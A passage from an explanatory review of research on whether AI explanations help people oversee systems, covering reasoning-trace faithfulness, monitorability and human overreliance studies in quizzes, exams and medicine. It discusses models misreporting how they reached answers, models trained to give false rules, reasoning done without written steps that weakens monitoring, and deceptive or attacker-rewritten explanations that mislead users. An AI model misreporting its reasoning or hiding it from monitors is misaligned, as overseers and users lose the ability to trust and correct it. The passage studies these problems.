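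Better explanations would not remove all the remaining prediction errors, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, this inconsistency alone would have limited a perfect predictor to a gain of about 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with its explanations. The main tests covered only questions with two possible answers and gave the models no obvious incentive to hide anything, unlike the Pando models, which researchers had trained to give false rules.

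A high score also doesn't mean that the model's reasons are good. The explanation "because it is orange" would let a predictor foresee every answer the basketball classifier gives. The prediction test detects when a model misreports how it reached an answer, but a reader still has to find invalid arguments separately.

### Hard problems without written steps

Both tests need a written explanation to examine, and newer models can do more without one. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about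 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

If a model can solve a problem without written steps, any steps it writes may have played no part in producing the answer. The steps could form a valid proof, which a reader could check, and still be inaccurate about how the model found the solution. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra. They ask developers to publish five measures of how far people can rely on reasoning traces, including scores on a range of faithfulness tests. In their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each measure had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five.

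## Experiments with people who cannot check the answer themselves

People who cannot check an answer have to judge it partly by how good the reasoning sounds, whether or not the reasoning trace is faithful. Researchers measure how well people do this by showing them an AI system's answers, some right and some wrong, and asking which ones they accept. They call it overreliance when people accept wrong answers, and appropriate reliance when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

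### Why averages hide the effect

The basic experiment compares answers shown alone with answers shown alongside explanations. Researchers have to make this comparison separately for right and wrong answers. Let p be the share of the system's answers that are right, R the share of right answers that people accept, and W the share of wrong answers that they accept. The share of answers that people judge correctly is then

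accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

Suppose half the answers are right, and explanations raise the share that people accept by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. People's accuracy in judging the answers stays the same, because the extra right answers they accept cancel out the extra wrong ones. Average trust goes up, which a developer might report as a success, even though people now accept 10 more of every 100 wrong answers.

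Kim and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. A fictional AI system called Theta answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct. Some of Theta's answers also came with links to sources, but the table covers only those without links.

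| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the questions were chosen to be misleading. The explanations improved accuracy slightly, but they also raised acceptance of wrong answers by almost 5 percentage points, though a difference that small could be chance in a sample of this size. Among answers with links, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by almost 9 points, from 68.2% to 76.9%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

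Participants thought Theta justified its wrong answers about as well as its right ones, rating the justifications 5.51 and 5.52 respectively on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it added one.

### Exam questions with half the answers wrong

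*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on much harder questions, taken from the JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Participants were high-school graduates who knew enough physics, chemistry and mathematics to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

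The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone;
- the answer and DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer and a short summary of that trace, written by another model;
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which a model argued that the answer was right;
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, in which a model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

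The reasons against an answer were often generic. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had solved an integral correctly. The second half of the two-sided explanation listed mistakes someone might make in such a problem, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, or calculating one part as −1 instead of 1 and so arriving at option B, but it did not point to any mistake in the solution itself.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust | Explanations rated helpful |
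| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

False trust is the measure that gives the paper its title:

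false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

When participants saw only the answer, this figure was 54.2 ÷ (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%, the highest in the study. Every kind of explanation lowered it. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that reasoning traces and post hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation.

The confusion arises because false trust can fall either when people accept fewer wrong answers or when they accept more right ones. The one-sided explanation lowered false trust only by leading people to accept more right answers. They also accepted slightly more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Someone worried about errors getting through would therefore rank it worst of the five, while someone looking only at false trust would prefer it to the answer alone. A product team going by users' ratings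 would choose it over all the others.

People rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. One-sided explanations scored highest, even though DeepSeek-V3 wrote them using only the problem and DeepSeek-R1's answer. Reasoning traces, which at least come from the model that answered, scored lowest. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right about whether it was correct 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and were right about 67%.

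### What 25 people per condition can support

Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so each acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Acceptance of wrong answers was 4 points higher with one-sided explanations, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. The evidence of an increase is somewhat better for right answers, where one-sided explanations and traces each raised acceptance by about 14 points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 27. These ranges are a little too narrow because they treat each person's eight judgements as independent.

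The abstract goes further, saying that traces and post hoc explanations increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness", but people accepted 54% of wrong answers both with the trace and with no explanation. It also says that only two-sided explanations really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who read the trace were just as accurate, at about 60%. The trace led people to accept more right answers. The two-sided explanation did this to a lesser extent, but also led them to reject more wrong ones.

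Palod and colleagues compared the two-sided explanation with each of the other four conditions on three measures of behaviour. Two of these 12 comparisons were significant at the usual 5% level. Compared with the two-sided explanation, people accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017) and were less accurate with the answer alone (p = 0.032). Twelve independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance nearly half the time, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler calculation in the paper's appendix puts the two-sided explanation's gain in accuracy over the answer alone between −3 and 17 points.

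The advantage of two-sided explanations over one-sided ones is therefore plausible but needs a larger study. Their advantage over traces is even more doubtful. On problems that participants said they could not solve, accuracy was 58.9% with the trace, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation, 51.2% with the one-sided explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone. The experiment was meant to represent people in this position, and for them false trust was also lowest with the trace.

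### Explanations written to defend wrong answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested 589 people in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw an AI system's verdict of true or false, and could then revise the rating. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw an explanation. Both groups received some honest feedback and some deceptive feedback, in which the system called a true statement false or a false one true.

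Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than wrong verdicts without explanations did. The verdicts were equally wrong in both groups, so the difference was due to the explanations. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. Neither a tendency towards reflective thinking nor low trust in AI reliably protected people.

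However, participants found explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning that the reasons seemed to support the verdict but did not. Checking the logic does not protect readers from a valid argument with false premises. To detect a false premise, they have to know the facts or look them up.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied the same danger as a security problem. They considered an attacker who cannot change a system's answers but can rewrite its explanations, for example by tampering with the software between the model and the user. Their 205 participants each saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law. The system answered 10 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and gave an explanation each time. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

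The headline result, that people trusted right and wrong answers almost equally (4.59 and 4.53 on average), covers only the roughly 65% of cases in which participants said they had relied on the explanation. Anyone who spotted an error from their own knowledge would probably have said so instead, and so been left out of this comparison. Among people who said they relied on prior knowledge, average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Across all cases, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher, so participants could tell the two apart to some extent.

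The experiment also cannot show that explanations raised trust, because nobody saw an answer without one. It gives better evidence about when bad explanations convince people. On easy questions, trust in wrong answers was 1.3 points lower than trust in right ones, while on hard questions it was 0.2 points higher. People also trusted wrong answers about medicine and health more than right ones (5.10 against 4.76), but in law and social science they trusted wrong answers much less (3.92 against 5.04).

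Fan and colleagues also varied the style of the explanations. Citations and statistics in a neutral tone tended to be the most persuasive, while flattery and appeals to emotion usually did worse. The ranking of particular combinations of styles is less reliable, because each of the 126 combinations had only about 50 ratings of wrong answers, so some of the best and worst results are probably luck. Before the experiment, the researchers discarded the explanations that scored lowest for trustworthiness. That is reasonable for studying an attacker, who would do the same, but it makes the explanations more convincing than those an ordinary system would produce.

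### More persuasion and more detail

Most AI systems are not designed to deceive anyone, but their developers may still want explanations to be persuasive. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of persuasive explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain income. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of them saw no explanation. The others saw one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

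None of the explanations reliably changed people's accuracy. But people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none, and somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. Extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, did not increase this effect further and made people slower to decide.

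Relying more on a system that is right 70% of the time should improve accuracy, unless the added reliance is mainly on its wrong predictions. Suppose an explanation makes people follow 3 more of every 100 right predictions and 7 more of every 100 wrong ones. The gain in accuracy is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points and the loss is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points, so accuracy doesn't change. Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern. Much of the increase in reliance was on wrong predictions, and people who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, explanations failed to help even though participants learned the right answer after every case and could have adjusted.

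People can also come to trust a system because its explanation includes true information that has no bearing on the decision. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States. It used only race and gender, predicting that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most people in the data passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicted a pass for everyone (94.8%).

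The 83 participants each judged eight candidates after seeing the model's predictions. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all this plus charts of the candidate's grades and test scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but the profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results, not the model's predictions. This helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

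People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two. They also accepted 89.3% of its errors, compared with 75.3%. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule. The groups were small, but the result is troubling because the added detail made people less suspicious of a model that was not assessing legal ability. A sensible examiner would look at grades and test scores, so readers could easily assume that the model did too.

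### Errors that readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in reasoning to find out which ones people notice. They showed each of 800 participants a picture, a description of a situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether somebody's behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had either a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

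| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest to notice. Since 15.5% of readers reported an error even in sound reasoning, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state, in which case accepting the argument was not a mistake. Even so, missing steps matter more in practice than the other faults, because Park and colleagues found that they were the most common fault in the reasoning of all six current models they examined.

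Readers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as readers of sound reasoning did (3.12 versus 3.23), while those who reported an error trusted it much less (1.99). The experiment cannot establish whether noticing an error lowered people's trust or whether people who already disliked the verdict looked harder for errors. In either case, people who agreed with a verdict checked the reasoning less.

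Participants also reported errors less often when the reasoning was worded confidently. They reported errors in 40.5% of cases when it used phrases such as "without doubt", and in 50.4% when it used cautious words such as "might" and "perhaps". Confident wording did not make them agree more or report more trust, so a survey about trust would not have detected this effect.

These detection rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. Participants first had to say whether there was an error, so they knew to look for one, while chatbot users get no such prompt. Moral questions are also unusual because readers can check the reasoning against their own sense of right and wrong. They may have nothing to check it against when the question is a chemistry exam problem.

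### What helped

Links to sources helped most reliably. In the experiment with Theta, adding links to a bare answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. The benefit was smaller when the response also contained an explanation. People were slightly less likely to click a link in that case, though the difference could be due to chance.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When the system's answer was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't click. People who chose to click may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may account for only part of the difference. Most people who clicked still accepted the wrong answer, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links could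 do harm by making a wrong answer look better supported.

In a smaller study, the same researchers watched 16 people answer questions using ChatGPT. In 11 cases, a participant reached the right answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these the participant had checked sources. Asking ChatGPT for more explanation had much less effect. After a second round in which participants could challenge ChatGPT's answer or request more detail, they changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose more often than it fell.

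People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Developers can't rely on a model to contradict itself whenever it is wrong, but software could look for contradictions and highlight them.

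| Change | Study | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources added to the answer alone | Kim and colleagues | 78.2% → 68.2% | 67.2% → 73.4% |
| Sources added to an answer with an explanation | Kim and colleagues | 82.8% → 76.9% | 78.2% → 79.9% |
| Contradictory instead of consistent explanation | Kim and colleagues | 83.3% → 69.7% | not tested |
| Two-sided explanation added to the answer alone | Palod and colleagues | 54.2% → 46.9% | 60.4% → 67.7% |
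| Two-sided instead of one-sided explanation | Palod and colleagues | 58.0% → 46.9% | 74.0% → 67.7% |

Counterarguments can also lead people to reject right answers, and this matters more when the system is usually right. Both experiments used systems that were wrong half the time, far more often than most people would tolerate. Suppose instead that a system gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and that people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the exam experiment. Replacing one-sided explanations with two-sided ones would stop people from accepting about 6 wrong answers but lead them to reject about 60 more right ones. The change would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 11 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

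## Experiments with doctors, analysts and other professionals

Professionals can compare an explanation with what they already know, which most people in the experiments above could not do. If expertise protects people from misleading explanations, then explanations should help professionals accept right answers without making them accept more wrong ones.

Two studies from 2020 gave early reasons for doubt. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use popular interpretability tools to look for common faults in data and models, and surveyed 197. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much.

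In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied a bail decision model that relied on race and gender. They produced explanations that closely matched the model's decisions but cited correlated features instead. Among people with legal training, these explanations raised trust in the model almost tenfold compared with an explanation that revealed its use of race and gender. Lawyers know that race is an improper reason to deny bail, but they can't use that knowledge to judge the model if the explanation leaves race out.

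### Lay people judging moles

The mole example comes from a much larger study by Xu and colleagues, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures as the earlier preprint.

In one of its two experiments, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanomas or harmless moles. The researchers chose the photographs so that, for every participant, the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw the AI's label and confidence. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw a heat map, three similar photographs with the same label, or written reasons from GPT-4V. Some participants judged each photograph on their own before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw the answer from the start.

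| Assistance | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The figures are differences, in percentage points, from people's unaided judgements. In the first two columns, the types of assistance that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This is the pattern to expect if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them decide when to follow it.

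Compared with the bare label, the extra gain from written reasons when the AI was right could be chance (p = 0.18), and so could the extra loss when it was wrong (p = 0.11). But written reasons widened the gap between the AI-right and AI-wrong cases by about 11 points, which is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.03).

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. Even poor written reasons persuaded people. When the AI was right, they improved people's accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points more than poor heat maps or poorly matched photographs did.

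### When the average gain hides a loss

Adding written reasons to the bare label gained 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and lost 6.5 when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, the average effect is

net gain = 4.8 × p − 6.5 × (1 − p)

The net effect is zero when p, the share of cases the AI gets right, is 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. Written reasons help on average if the AI is right more often than that, and do harm otherwise. In this experiment the AI was right 83.3% of the time, so the net gain was 4.0 − 1.1 = 2.9 points, which could be due to chance (p-value 0.10).

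The break-even point is only a rough guide, because both numbers behind it are uncertain and people who noticed that an AI was wrong nearly half the time would probably follow it less readily. An AI past the break-even point can also leave people worse off than having no AI. By the same figures, an AI that was right 60% of the time would leave them 0.4 points worse off with written reasons and 0.7 points worse off with the bare label.

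The average can also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose people judge 1,200 photographs, and the AI is right about 1,000 of them. Written reasons would lead people to judge 48 more of those 1,000 correctly and 13 fewer of the other 200, a net improvement of 35. But if their job is to catch the AI's mistakes, only the 200 matter, and the written reasons make them worse at judging those.

A more accurate AI would make this harder to notice. If it were right 99% of the time and people reacted in the same way, the average gain from written reasons would rise to 4.7 points, although people would still catch fewer of its errors. An extra mistake may also do more harm than an extra correct judgement does good. At the AI's accuracy in the experiment, written reasons would do net harm if that ratio were above about 3.7.

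Across all types of assistance in this experiment, the AI raised people's accuracy on harmless moles by about 11 percentage points. It raised their accuracy on melanomas by only half a point, which could be chance. People therefore raised fewer false alarms, but there is little sign that they found more cancers.

### Whether the physicians resisted the AI

In the other experiment by Xu and colleagues, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of various skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each, with no list to choose from. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, compared with about 79% for the AI.

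| Assistance | Change in accuracy of the physicians' first diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Label and confidence only | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +21.6 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 |
| Written reasons | +17.7 |

Written reasons helped the lay people more than any other type of assistance did, but they helped the physicians least. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any type of assistance. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a firewall.

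The results are weaker evidence that physicians resist wrong AI answers than they appear. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. If a physician who would have been wrong anyway adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis instead, the AI has misled the physician but accuracy stays the same. The lay people chose between two answers and were right about 70% of the time unaided, so their accuracy could fall much further. To measure resistance, researchers would need to count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong answer.

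The groups were also small. Each combination of the four types of assistance and two orders had only about 19 physicians, and each physician saw two or three wrong AI answers. Physicians did 8 points worse with written reasons than with the bare label, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 21 points worse to 4 points better.

The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students to see whether experience mattered. They classed participants as deferential if they answered correctly only on images the AI had got right. Deference was about 7 percentage points more common among the students than among the physicians, after adjustment for other differences (p = 0.04).

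But this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of ability. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two difficult images wrong 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that people classed as deferential were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Some of them may have followed the AI too readily, while others didn't know the answers.

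There is better evidence that the physicians used written reasons to judge their own certainty. Without the AI, their confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.08). With written reasons, the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit also appeared when the AI was wrong. For lay people, written reasons weakened the correlation when the AI was wrong. So an explanation might help a doctor decide when to seek a second opinion even if it doesn't improve the diagnosis.

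### Seeing the AI's answer first

Columbia DBMI also reports that physicians became noticeably more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. With written reasons, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher in the AI-first groups, but this difference was not statistically significant and relies on the same measure of deference.

Whether the AI came first made no clear difference to final accuracy. Once both groups had seen the same information, their accuracy differed by about half a point among lay people and 2 points among physicians. The abstract does report worse outcomes on the images the AI got wrong when the AI came first, but the evidence for this in the main results is mostly the share of deferential participants.

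Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, describes a possible remedy in which users commit to a diagnosis before the AI suggests other conditions to consider. This precaution is sensible and gives a hospital a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the advice, but this experiment doesn't show that it leads to better diagnoses.

### Medical students who already had the right answer

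Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, measured beliefs more finely in 257 students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese medical school. Each student read 15 clinical cases and, for each one, divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses before and after seeing a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw reasons, such as the symptoms that pointed to appendicitis. Students earned more money when they put more points on the correct diagnosis.

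When the AI was right, students who saw its explanations put an average of 93.7 points on the correct diagnosis, compared with 87.4 for those who saw none, a gain of 6.3. When it was wrong, they put 9.4 points on the correct diagnosis, compared with 14.3, a loss of 4.9. The paper's abstract instead gives a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6, and its text gives a third pair of figures. Explanations help on average if the AI is right more than 44% of the time, using these averages, or 52%, using the abstract's figures. The AI was right more often than that, so the explanations helped on average, but the size of the benefit is unclear. At the AI's actual accuracy, it is about 3.3 points using the averages and 1.9 using the abstract's figures.

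Some students had chosen the right diagnosis before the AI gave a wrong one. They initially put about 80 points on the correct answer. This fell to 36 after a wrong recommendation without reasons, and to 21 when the recommendation came with reasons. The recommendation alone therefore caused most of the loss, and the reasons added to it. The paper's introduction attributes the extra loss of 14 points to students who were uncertain, but the result is for students who were initially right.

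Students who began with the wrong diagnosis benefited most when the AI was right. They ended with 88 points on the correct answer if they saw the AI's reasons and 75 if they didn't. An explanation can therefore correct one student and mislead another, because it makes both more willing to change their minds.

Khanna and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. Suppose a student has no idea which diagnosis is right and puts 20 points on each. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other options, the student should then put 73 points on the diagnosis it recommends. A student who puts 88 points on it is treating the AI as 88% accurate.

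| | Apparent trust without reasons | Apparent trust with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The students trusted the AI too much even without reasons for its answers, and adding reasons increased that trust by 3 or 4 points whether the AI was right or wrong. They did trust it less when it was wrong, but the reasons did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

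Some students saw probabilities, such as 60% for one diagnosis and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. Giving reasons still lowered belief in the right diagnosis, by 6.6 points when the AI's probabilities were misleading, compared with 3.1 points when it gave a single wrong answer. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

A smaller trial gave a less favourable result. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of AI explanation or to none. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. When the explanations were misleading, the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The two studies may conflict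 less than they seem to, because a trial this small could easily miss a gain of a few points. Teng's students were also less advanced, so they may have been less able to use a good explanation.

### Radiologists and the format of an explanation

The most encouraging results for explanations come from practising radiologists. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and a short description. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

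In one case, a woman had been blind in one eye for several years and had a mass behind it and signs of cancer elsewhere. She had melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step version reached this diagnosis by connecting the blindness with the tumours. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma.

| Output | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
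| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasons improved accuracy by 7.2 points compared with the short answer (p = 0.04). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists identify errors, but the last column shows that radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasons as with the short answer. Step-by-step reasons look much better when compared with the list, but mainly because the list did so badly.

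Part of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it gave step-by-step reasons and 15 when it gave a short answer, a difference worth up to 5 points of a radiologist's score. Step-by-step reasons kept their advantage when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But they had no significant advantage in the cases where the AI did equally well in every format, and the list had the highest score there.

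The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to flaws in the AI's reasoning. When its diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the step-by-step reasons were correct and 94% of the time if the reasons contained an error. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who had its help. In that situation, people can score better by agreeing with the AI more often, so a higher score is not evidence of better oversight.

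The list's failure suggests that showing alternatives may not reduce overreliance. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations appeared to help students reject wrong exam answers, but those explanations gave reasons against the AI's answer. A list of five diagnoses can instead give the impression that the right one must be among them, which Spitzer and colleagues suggest discouraged radiologists from looking for another.

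### Screening new ideas

Outside medicine, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested explanations in a real selection process in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). Their 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals for improving health equity. Of these evaluators, 72 were experts and 156 were community members, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, which summarises the 2024 version of the research. One group worked alone, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third also saw its reasons.

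Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those who worked alone, especially when it recommended rejection. They also made better decisions, whether or not the AI gave reasons. The reasons increased agreement with the AI but did not improve decisions further. Evaluators seemed to rely on how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across the selection criteria.

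The title of the 2024 version included the phrase "Narrative AI Advantage" as a question, while the 2025 version refers to an "oversight paradox". The later paper reports some evidence that reasons led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. That would be a serious drawback in a competition meant to find new ideas, but it is hard to confirm because nobody learns how a rejected proposal would have turned out.

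### Where the results conflict

The table compares answers given with written reasons to answers given without them. In the radiology study, the comparison is to answers given with only a brief explanation. Accuracy figures are in percentage points, and for the medical students they refer to points placed on the correct diagnosis.

| Participants | Study | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong | Overall effect |
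| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lay people | Xu and colleagues | +4.8 | −6.5 | +2.9 |
| Novice medical students | Teng and colleagues | no significant gain | significant loss | – |
| Advanced medical students | Khanna and colleagues | +6.3 | −4.9 | +3.3 |
| Primary care physicians | Xu and colleagues | −10.0 | +2.8 | −8.1 |
| Radiologists | Spitzer and colleagues | followed as often or more | followed about as often | +7.2 |
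| Innovation evaluators | Lane and colleagues | – | – | no gain in quality |

The physicians are the only group for whom written reasons appear to have reduced the benefit of right answers, but all three figures in their row could be due to chance. The results conflict more on whether explanations help experts at all. Besides the radiologists' results, there is some evidence that explanations help dermatologists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with a plain AI and 82.7% when it also explained its answers (p = 0.013). However, 20 of them did worse with explanations, compared with 34 who did better.

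These dermatologists were judging melanomas, which are their speciality, with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's, whereas Xu's physicians were generalists trying to name diseases they usually could not identify unaided. A doctor may need to know a lot about the particular problem, not just about medicine, before an explanation becomes useful. That would fit most of the results in the table, but no study here compared people with different levels of this expertise on the same task, with the same AI and explanations, and measured how often they adopted the AI's errors.

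Experts' own impressions cannot establish whether explanations help them diagnose correctly. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their diagnoses. Xu and colleagues cite it as finding no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, including the list that led them to accept most of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

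## Cases in which explanations exposed a fault or missed it

In many of the experiments above, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. But explanations have also helped people find faults in particular systems, including some that accuracy tests had missed.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

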